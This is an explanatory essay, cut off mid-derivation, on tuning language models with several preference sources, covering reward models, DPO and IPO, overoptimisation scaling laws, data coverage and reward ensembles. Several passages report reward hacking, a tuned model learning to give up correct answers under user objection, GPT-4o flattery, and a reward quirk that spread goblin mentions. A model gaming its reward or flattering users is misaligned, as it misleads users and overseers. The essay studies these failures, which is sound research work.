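# Tuning language models on several preference sources: generalisation, robustness and overfitting to one preference

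## What does it mean to tune a model on several preference sources?

A language model is a computer program that continues a text word by word. It learns to do this by imitating very large collections of text, much of it from the internet. Imitation alone does not make a good assistant, because those collections contain false, rude and useless answers along with good ones. Developers therefore train the model further. In one of the later stages, called preference tuning, they collect pairs of answers to the same request, with a judgement of which answer is better, and adjust the model to give answers like the better ones more often.

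A preference source is anything that supplies these judgements, such as a published dataset, paid annotators, a second language model acting as judge, a program that checks answers against a rule, or a model that scores answers. A common claim is that a model tuned on several sources copes better with new tasks, and fits any one preference less closely, than a model tuned on one source. "Source", "new" and "fits" each have more than one meaning in this claim, and the meanings are hard to tell apart without knowing how preference tuning works.

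### From two answers to a tuned model

A model is given the request "In under 40 words, tell a ten-year-old why the sky is blue" and writes two answers. Answer A has 23 words: "Sunlight holds all the colours. Air bounces the blue part around more than the rest, so blue reaches your eyes from every side." Answer B is an accurate paragraph of 70 words about wavelengths and air molecules. An annotator chooses A. The request, the chosen answer and the rejected answer make up one preference pair, and a preference dataset is a long list of such pairs.

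The next step turns choices into numbers. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a score $r$ and lets the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it in the form

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the probability is 0.73, so about 73 annotators in 100 should choose A. Adding five points to both scores changes nothing. A score has meaning only next to the score of another answer to the same request.

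A reward model is a neural network that learns these scores. It is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all pairs. For the sky pair, the loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores A one point higher than B, and 1.31 if it scores B one point higher. The trained model is meant to also give accurate scores to answers that nobody has judged.

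Then comes the model that developers actually want to improve, which the literature calls the policy. It answers requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from, so the objective contains a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

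Here $x$ is the request, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started as. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalised. The exact solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the starting model can only write A or B, writes A 20% of the time, and A's reward is one point higher than B's. Weakening the penalty makes the tuned policy write A more often, from 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$ to 65% with $\beta = 0.5$ and practically always with $\beta = 0.1$.

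A reward model can also be used without tuning the policy. In best-of-n, the unchanged policy writes n answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. Four samples from the starting model include A at least once in 59% of cases, so the user sees A 59% of the time instead of 20%. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists this ranking of outputs as one of three uses of reward models, along with selecting training data and training the policy.

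Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, leaves the reward model out. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution also works backwards: if scores determine the best policy, then a policy determines the scores for which it would be best, up to a constant for each request. Putting those implied scores into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right).$$

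Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.5$, once training has raised the policy's probability of A from 20% to 65% and lowered that of B from 80% to 35%, the expression in brackets equals 1 and the loss is 0.31, the same gap and loss as with the reward model above. In practice, a DPO recipe has no separate scores to add up, so several sources have to be combined through the pairs themselves or through the weights of several finished models.

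### Four meanings of "source"

In the simplest sense, the sources are different datasets or tasks, such as preference pairs about science for children, code or dangerous requests. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected two such datasets for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For the first, crowdworkers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful answer. For the second, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful one.

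"Several sources" can also mean several groups of people. Parents might choose answer A for the sky request, while physics teachers might choose answer B. Groups can disagree about the same pair of answers, whereas datasets on different tasks seldom have a pair in common.

On a third reading, the sources are different kinds of judge. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct human feedback, feedback from models, and simple rules of thumb such as "larger models give better answers than smaller ones". An automatic checker is also a kind of judge. For example, a word counter passes A and fails B, whatever anyone thinks of the explanation. Mixing judges is an old practice for this field. As Zhong and colleagues recount, *Constitutional AI* (2022) trained its reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements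 of harmlessness.

Finally, a developer can train several reward models on the same data, for instance from different random starting points. Such an ensemble adds no new opinions, and its members differ only in scores that the data don't determine.

Descriptions of training data often confuse collections of requests with preference sources. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes the data for its human-feedback stage from three places: the HelpSteer3 dataset, a set of human votes from a public chatbot arena, and a synthetic safety set. But a single reward model scores all the answers in that stage.

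Developers can combine preference sources at different points in the pipeline. The simplest method is to pool the data by putting all pairs into one list and training a reward model or a policy on it. If 70 parents choose A and 30 teachers choose B, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A a reward 0.85 higher than B's, which predicts that 70% of choices will favour A.

When scores are combined, each source first scores the same answer separately. The scales of these scores matter, because a word counter that gives 0 or 1 has almost no influence beside a reward model whose scores run into the tens. *FLOORA* (2026), which describes a language model for architectural layouts, handles this by applying a function that keeps the reward model's score between −1 and 1 before combining it with automatically checkable rewards.

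A developer can also train one model per source and merge the models by averaging their weights (internal parameters). Merging is routine. For example, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a checkpoint that is a weighted average of two others, though these differed in learning rate and not in preferences. Distillation is a related method in which one model learns to reproduce the behaviour of several specialists. According to a review of recipes by Interconnects AI, DeepSeek used six specialists for V3.2 (December 2025) and more than ten domain experts for V4 (April 2026).

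Developers also differ on whether to train on all sources at once or in stages. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all its reinforcement learning tasks at once was more stable than training in stages and less prone to reward hacking, in which a model learns to give answers that score well but aren't good. But *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a larger model in the same family that was trained first on checkable tasks and then, in a separate stage, on human feedback.

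### Overfitting to what?

A model overfits when it learns the accidents of its sample. Label overfitting is the corresponding fault in preference tuning, and *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a small example. Three answers have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons of the first with the second but only one of the first with the third. The third answer wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, a reward model that fits the data perfectly scores the third answer infinitely higher than the first. More comparisons of these two answers would fix the problem.

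A policy is overoptimised when the score it is trained to raise keeps rising while a better measure of quality stalls or falls. To test for this, Bai and colleagues split their data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They tuned a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other, and the two scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples. Both halves came from the same crowdworkers under the same instructions, so optimising for a taste they all shared would have raised both scores.

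That leaves one-group fitting, where the tuned model serves one group or one criterion at the expense of others in the data. This can happen without any statistical error. In the pooled sky example, the reward model predicts the 70:30 split exactly, but with $\beta = 0.1$, A's reward lead of 0.85 still makes the policy write A 99.9% of the time, although 30 annotators in 100 wanted B. The same can happen with criteria. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other quality, while those trained on a mixture of the two datasets learned both.

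### New in what respect?

Most papers use "generalisation" to mean how well a model does on new prompts or tasks. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) found that gains from methods that learn from a fixed set of preference pairs did not transfer to another domain unless training included some adaptation to it.

The tasks can also stay the same while the evaluator changes. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) tuned small models on medical, legal and financial questions with various AI judges, then had frontier models grade the results. The training judge that agreed best with the frontier graders did not consistently produce the best tuned model. Measuring how well two evaluators agree is therefore a poor substitute for tuning a model on one and testing it with the other.

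New users are people whose preferences are missing from the data. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) trains a model on opposed preferences about the same scenario and argues that this prepares it for unseen or mixed preferences better than training on a single preference does. The argument depends on how well the trained preferences cover the range of possible ones, and on how sharply the model's error changes from one preference to the next.

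A complete version of the general claim has to specify the kind of source and the outcome. It would say that a policy tuned on judgements from several datasets, groups, kinds of judge or reward models does better than the same policy after the same amount of tuning on one. "Better" could mean better performance on new tasks, with new evaluators or for new users, or it could mean less label overfitting, less overoptimisation or less one-group fitting. Four meanings of source and six outcomes make 24 statements, and most have a counterpart about reward models instead of policies. Evidence for one statement can be irrelevant to another. For example, an experiment in which five reward models trained on the same data slow down overoptimisation gives no reason to think that annotators from five countries will produce a model that suits users in a sixth.

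### What goes into a current recipe

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient case because the institute published its data and ablations. The chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, first imitates example answers, then goes through DPO on about 260,000 pairs, then through reinforcement learning. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, break the DPO data down into three parts:

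- 125,000 pairs follow a rule of thumb about size. The chosen answer comes from a model with 32 billion parameters, the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, and no judge reads either. The idea goes back to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), according to which a clear difference in quality can teach a model something even when the better answer is not especially good.
- In another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 judges answers from a pool of 23 open models.
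- The remaining 10,000 pairs are longer conversations, in which the final answers again come from a stronger and a weaker model.

The requests come from 23 collections, but the judgements are of only two kinds, and neither involves a human annotator reading the pair. In the reinforcement learning stage, the source of the judgement depends on the request. A program compares mathematical answers with a reference, a set of tests checks code, and an AI judge assesses open-ended chat. Ettinger and colleagues drop the KL penalty at this stage and report that this did not lead to overoptimisation.

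They also compared the DPO sources on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model. The average covers nine benchmarks, and the other columns show scores on reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard), competition mathematics (MATH) and instructions that a program can check (IFEval).

| Preference data | Average | BIG-Bench Hard | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 |
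| GPT-judged pairs | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 |
| Size rule | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 |
| Both | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 |

The mixture beats the size rule, the better single source, by an average of 2.8 points across nine benchmarks. This supports combining two kinds of judgement, but less strongly than the average suggests. BIG-Bench Hard alone accounts for more than two thirds of the gain, and without it the lead shrinks to about one point. The size rule does slightly better on three of the nine benchmarks. The team also used its benchmark suite to choose data sizes and checkpoints, so these were not wholly new tasks.

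Both kinds of judgement also favour longer answers, because large models write more than small ones and AI judges tend to prefer them. Pooling the two could not remove this bias, so the team filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs to limit the difference in length to 100 tokens (word fragments).

Another quirk, giving up a correct answer when the user objects, came mainly from one preference source, the size rule. Blank and colleagues found that the model did this 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after it. Training on the size rule alone gave a rate of 35%, while training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full rise. The larger of the two models behind the size rule gives up correct answers 22.5 times as often as the smaller, and the tuned model picked up that difference from pairs that contain no visible example of it.

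*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with automatic checkers only, on the ground that noise from a learned reward model could overwhelm the training signal. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, presents a human-judged dataset built at NVIDIA. It has 40,476 response pairs covering general requests, science, code and 13 languages other than English. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, drawn from a pool of more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions.

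Wang and colleagues then kept the three judgements closest to one another, discarded the pair if these still lay more than two points apart, and rounded their average. They left out pairs whose average rounded to zero when training reward models. These rules therefore exclude from that training any pair on which the three remaining annotators disagree about which answer is better. The sky pair would be excluded if they split over it as the parents and the teachers did.

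## What goes wrong when a model is optimised against one reward?

Even a reward model trained on carefully filtered judgements, such as those in HelpSteer3, only approximates what the annotators prefer, so it overrates some answers and underrates others. The harder a developer optimises against its scores, the more the overrated answers matter, which is how overoptimisation begins.

### How the gold reward rises and falls

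Tracking the effect with human judges would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. The score from a smaller model is called the proxy reward. The team then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the large one.

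The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell. Two simple formulas fit the gold curves well. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the gain in gold reward is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how fast the improvement wears off. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples per request, then tested it with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold at the very start, where its slope is infinite.

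The best-of-n curve has slope $a - 2bd$, so it peaks at $d = a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, it peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4. The KL divergence for best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so reaching the peak takes about 147 samples.

| Samples per request | KL divergence | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
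| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Four samples already give almost two thirds of the possible gain. The gain falls to zero only at $d = 4$, which would take 24 million samples per request, so with these values best-of-n becomes impractical long before it makes answers worse than the original ones. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced. Its gain peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the value of $d$ at the peak, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$.

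When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of reward against distance, much as ending the training early would have done. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. If longer answers are always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of gold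 reward on average, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but doesn't fall.

### What larger reward models and more judgements change

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Halving $b$ in the best-of-n formula doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain at the peak. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a better position, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

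Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to it.

Gao and colleagues found no equally neat law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain obeys

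$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the best of $N$ normal draws lies at most about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(2pM)$, moving further from the original policy can't raise the bound and risks overoptimisation.

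More data therefore raises the ceiling very slowly. Increasing the number of relevant comparisons from a thousand to a million raises it only from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained much smaller proxies on them. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, against 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

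The experiment selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy. Each request had 300 comparisons, so adding comparisons meant adding requests, and the improvement may come as much from the wider range of requests as from the larger number of judgements.

Both teams used a single preference source, the gold model, and measured how well a proxy copies it. This setup can show label overfitting and overoptimisation, but not whether a policy neglects one preference in favour of another. It also leaves out any gap between the gold model and people, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation, since annotators may themselves choose answers that only look right.

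### Unfamiliar answers are harder to score than unfamiliar requests

If reward models fail on answers unlike their training data, the failure should be observable without any tuning. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes two ways the data can change. In a prompt shift, the requests come from a new domain. In a response shift, the requests stay the same, but the answers come from a different model or from a policy that has changed since the reward model learned to score it.

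*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested how well one openly available reward model picked the better of two summaries under both shifts. The team machine-translated the requests, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and compared the results with those for the English originals. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gave the better summary the higher score. Calibration error is the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated reward model that is 80% confident about each of 100 pairs gets about 80 of them right.

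| Requests | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the requests removed 9% of the reward model's lead over chance (50%), and translating the summaries removed 30%. Tuning causes the more damaging kind of shift, because the policy's answers change during training even if the requests stay the same.

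In a second test, LeVine and colleagues controlled the size of the shift by replacing, inserting or deleting random words. With mildly altered summaries, the reward model became overconfident because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence. Its confidence fell too when the summaries were heavily garbled, and its calibration was better than on the original text. Even completely random requests did less damage than they expected, which suggests this reward model bases much of its score on the summary alone.

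The mild case is the worrying one for a developer, because a policy early in tuning writes fluent answers that differ slightly from those in the training data. But the evidence is thin, since LeVine and colleagues tested only one reward model, and its drop in accuracy may partly reflect faulty translation. They don't claim that random word changes resemble any shift in real use. Annotators who preferred a summary might also not prefer it once it was garbled.

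High accuracy on familiar preference pairs is weak evidence that a reward model will stay reliable during tuning, because reward models that agree in testing can disagree once a policy has been tuned against them.

### Direct methods have the same problem

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though DPO trains no separate reward model to exploit as a proxy. They tuned models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, each with seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with those in the dataset.

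For all three methods, the share of comparisons won by the tuned model first rose and then fell as it moved further from the original. With a weak penalty, quality peaked after a quarter of the data and then declined, before the model had seen any pair twice. The smallest model moved furthest and got worse almost immediately. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence. The best-of-n formula, a parabola in $d$, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula.

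One of the usual checks during DPO training is how often the policy's implied scores favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between this accuracy and the quality of the model's summaries, so the check gave little warning of poor ones.

#### When every judgement points the same way

One explanation, which starts from the Bradley-Terry model, is that DPO overfits the preference data and in effect ignores the KL penalty when preferences are unanimous or nearly so. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises this as the argument behind a rival method, identity preference optimisation (IPO).

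If a share $p$ of annotators prefers answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry gap between the two answers' scores is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This gap is 2.2 for 90% agreement, 4.6 for 99%, 6.9 for 99.9% and infinite for unanimous agreement. The model in the sky example starts out writing A 20% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal tuned policy writes A 69%, 96% and 99.6% of the time in the first three cases. In the unanimous case it writes A every time, however large $\beta$ is, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite penalty.

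Preference pairs are often unanimous because only one annotator judged each pair, even when the population would split 70:30. About half of Olmo 3's preference pairs are also unanimous, because the size rule chooses the preferred response. Developers stop training before any gap becomes infinite, but the result then depends heavily on when they stop, and less on the penalty that was supposed to control it.

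IPO removes the infinity. As *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out, DPO and standard reinforcement learning from human feedback both maximise a transformed probability of winning, minus the KL penalty. The transformation is the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper limit. IPO uses the probability itself, which can't exceed 1. For a pair in which A won, its loss is

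$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The policy should thus raise the log-odds of A by a fixed amount, and the loss grows if it raises them further. With $\beta = 0.5$ the amount is 1, so the sky model should write A 40% of the time, even if a thousand annotators agree. The loss is then zero, but the model still writes the rejected answer more often than the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens whenever the original model favours the rejected answer by more than the fixed margin.

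*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. Summarisation experiments by Rafailov and colleagues partly support this result. IPO kept the models closer to the original and was less prone to overoptimisation, and the largest model showed little or none. The smaller models still deteriorated with IPO, so infinite gaps can't be the whole explanation.

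#### Answers that nobody compared

Both losses depend only on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, so they don't fix the total probability of the two. Suppose the sky model can also write a third answer, C, which appears in no pair and which nobody has judged. The model starts with 20% for A, 79% for B and 1% for C. If training lowers A to 10% and B to 1%, the DPO loss with $\beta = 0.5$ falls from 0.69 to 0.15, but the model now writes C 89% of the time. IPO has the same problem. Its loss is almost zero if A falls to 10% and B to 15%, which leaves 75% for C.

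Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, connect this weakness to how much data a guarantee requires. They use a coefficient that measures how well the dataset covers a policy $\pi$. For a single request it is

$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}(y)$ is the probability that answer $y$ appears in the data. If A makes up 50% of the answers in a dataset and C 1%, the coefficient is 2 for a policy that always writes A and 100 for one that always writes C. The known guarantees for DPO depend on the worst coefficient of any policy, here at least 100, even if the developer only wants to match the policy that writes A. If C never appears, the coefficient is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

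Barla and colleagues prove that a more cautious method needs good coverage only of the policy that the developer wants to match. The method splits one preference dataset into parts, tunes a policy on each and favours answers to which all of these policies assign high probability, so a single policy that has drifted towards C can no longer decide the outcome. The proof covers only finitely many requests and answers, with no similarities between them to exploit. The number of pairs required also grows with the square of the number of possible answers, which is enormous for ordinary text. The result is therefore more convincing as an explanation of one cause of overoptimisation than as a guide to how much data to collect.

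The accompanying experiments fit the theory. With DPO, the tuned models' win rate against the original model rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped markedly, for every starting model tried. With the cautious method, the win rate levelled off, provided the data was split into enough parts. Stopping DPO when its loss on held-out pairs was lowest did not select the best version, which is consistent with the weak link between ranking accuracy and quality in the summarisation experiments. These results come from one dataset cut into pieces, so they support caution about uncertain answers but don't show that using several preference sources helps.

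### A reward for one style that spread

Commercial models learn from many reward signals, and a fault in one can affect answers that have little to do with its purpose. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces such a fault in ChatGPT. Users could choose among several personalities, including "Nerdy", whose instructions described a playful and enthusiastic mentor. The reward signal that encouraged this style during training also happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures.

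OpenAI first noticed in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase looked harmless until GPT-5.4 brought a larger one. The company then found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy answer contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other answers.

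To find the cause, OpenAI compared how the reward signals scored answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This explained the goblins under the Nerdy personality, but the remaining third of the mentions came from answers without that personality.

OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training with and without the Nerdy instructions. The reward applied only when the instructions were present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. The company concluded that the habit had transferred from the rewarded condition to the other. This parallel rise is weaker evidence than retraining the same model without the reward would provide, but the audit of the reward signal makes the explanation plausible.

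A habit that one reward encouraged can also spread when developers reuse the model's answers as training examples, because the next model learns to imitate them. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

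Goblin metaphors do little harm, unlike the flattery that an update to GPT-4o produced in 2025. The case still complicates the claim about several preference sources, because the Nerdy reward was only one of many influences on the model and the others did not cancel its quirk. A second reward can counteract such a habit only if it gives lower scores to responses that show it, and a reward for correct code or sound medical advice would not normally penalise a goblin metaphor.

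OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added a written instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins.

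## Why might several sources help, and what limits the benefit?

A policy tuned against one reward can go wrong by moving to kinds of answer that nobody has judged, or by exploiting answers that the reward model overrates. Several preference sources might help with both problems. They can cover more kinds of answer, so fewer scores are guesses, and their errors may partly cancel when a developer averages their scores. A given set of sources can offer one of these benefits without the other. Four reward models trained on the same pairs may make errors that cancel, but they cover no more answers than one does. Four datasets on different tasks widen the coverage but leave little to average, because most answers resemble those in only one dataset.

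### Covering more of what a policy might write

Suppose that 99% of the answers in one dataset are short and 1% are long, while a second dataset has the opposite proportions. If each length counts as a single answer, the coverage coefficient that Barla and colleagues used is 100 for a policy that always writes long answers with the first dataset alone, and 2 with an equal mixture of both. The mixture raises the coefficient for a policy that always writes short answers, but only from 1.01 to 2. An equal mixture of $J$ datasets contains every answer at least $1/J$ as often as any one of them does, so its coefficient is at most $J$ times that of the best single dataset. Pooling is therefore a precaution with a limited downside for a developer who doesn't know which answers the tuned policy will favour.

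Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, bound how much poor coverage can harm a tuned policy. Suppose that, for every policy and every answer, the policy's probability of writing the answer is at most $C$ times the answer's probability in the data. If the scores implied by DPO also have a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the data, the tuned policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Halving $C$ or quartering $\varepsilon$ therefore halves the bound.

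Reinforcement learning with a bounded reward needs good coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the original model. But even a policy with a small KL divergence can make some answers much more likely than they were under the original model. With a KL divergence below 1, it can write an answer 10% of the time that the original model wrote once in 220,000 attempts. The method in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), like Barla and colleagues' cautious method, needs good coverage only of the policy it is meant to match. This suggests choosing new sources for the good answers they add.

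It also matters which answers annotators compare with each other. If a dataset only compares A with B and C with D, adding ten points to the scores of both C and D changes none of the predicted choices, so the data can't determine whether B is better than C. A second source that compares B with C makes it possible to tell. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) generalises this idea in a measure called connectivity. It is low if two reward models could agree on nearly all the training comparisons and still score the test answers very differently. Doubling the connectivity halves the paper's bound on the mean squared error of score differences.

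To see whether connectivity matters in practice, the team trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested the models on general requests from UltraFeedback, using a stronger reward model's choices as the correct answers. The margin in the table is the typical gap between the learned scores of two answers.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Margin | Accuracy |
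|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, and both did worse than SHP despite their larger margins, which fits the coverage argument. But HH-RLHF has slightly lower accuracy than PKU-SafeRLHF despite almost four times the connectivity, and four datasets are too few to separate the effect of coverage from that of other differences between them. Each reward model also learned from a single dataset, so the experiment helps with choosing a source but doesn't show the effect of combining several.

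More data from each source can't always make up for having too few sources. Shi, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Data Sources*, analyse a learner whose data come only from randomly altered versions of its task. Their example is a chatbot that has to learn common language structure from people with different habits. The sources can cover the task collectively, but each action that the best policy takes must appear in enough of them. The number required is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the acceptable loss, so halving the loss takes four times as many sources, even if each one supplies unlimited data. The theorem concerns learning from observed rewards rather than preference pairs, and assumes that the sources are independent and correct on average.

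Even a wide range of sources may not cover the answers that a tuned policy writes. Small changes in token probability multiply over a long answer. If a policy makes every token of a 200-token answer 5% more probable than it was in the data, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times as probable. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) concludes that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes" in realistic settings, and that a dataset collected in advance is unlikely to be enough to find the best policy. Collecting fresh judgements of the policy's own answers addresses this problem more directly than adding another fixed dataset.

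### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

Averaging can help when several sources score the same answer. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse scores that a developer has first put on a common scale. In the simplest version of their model, source $j$ gives answer $a$ the score

$$r_j(a) = q(a) + c(a) + u_j(a).$$

Here $q$ is the answer's true quality, $c$ is an error that all sources share, and $u_j$ is source $j$'s own error. Both errors average zero over the possible answers to a request, and the sources' own errors are independent of each other and of the shared error. A source may also add a constant to its scores for all answers to the same request, but that doesn't change which answer wins.

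Let $s^2$ be the variance of each source's total error and $\rho$ the average correlation between the errors of two sources. The variance of the average error is the sum of $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, divided by $J^2$:

$$v = \frac{J s^2 + J(J-1)\rho s^2}{J^2} = s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \rho\,\frac{J-1}{J}\right).$$

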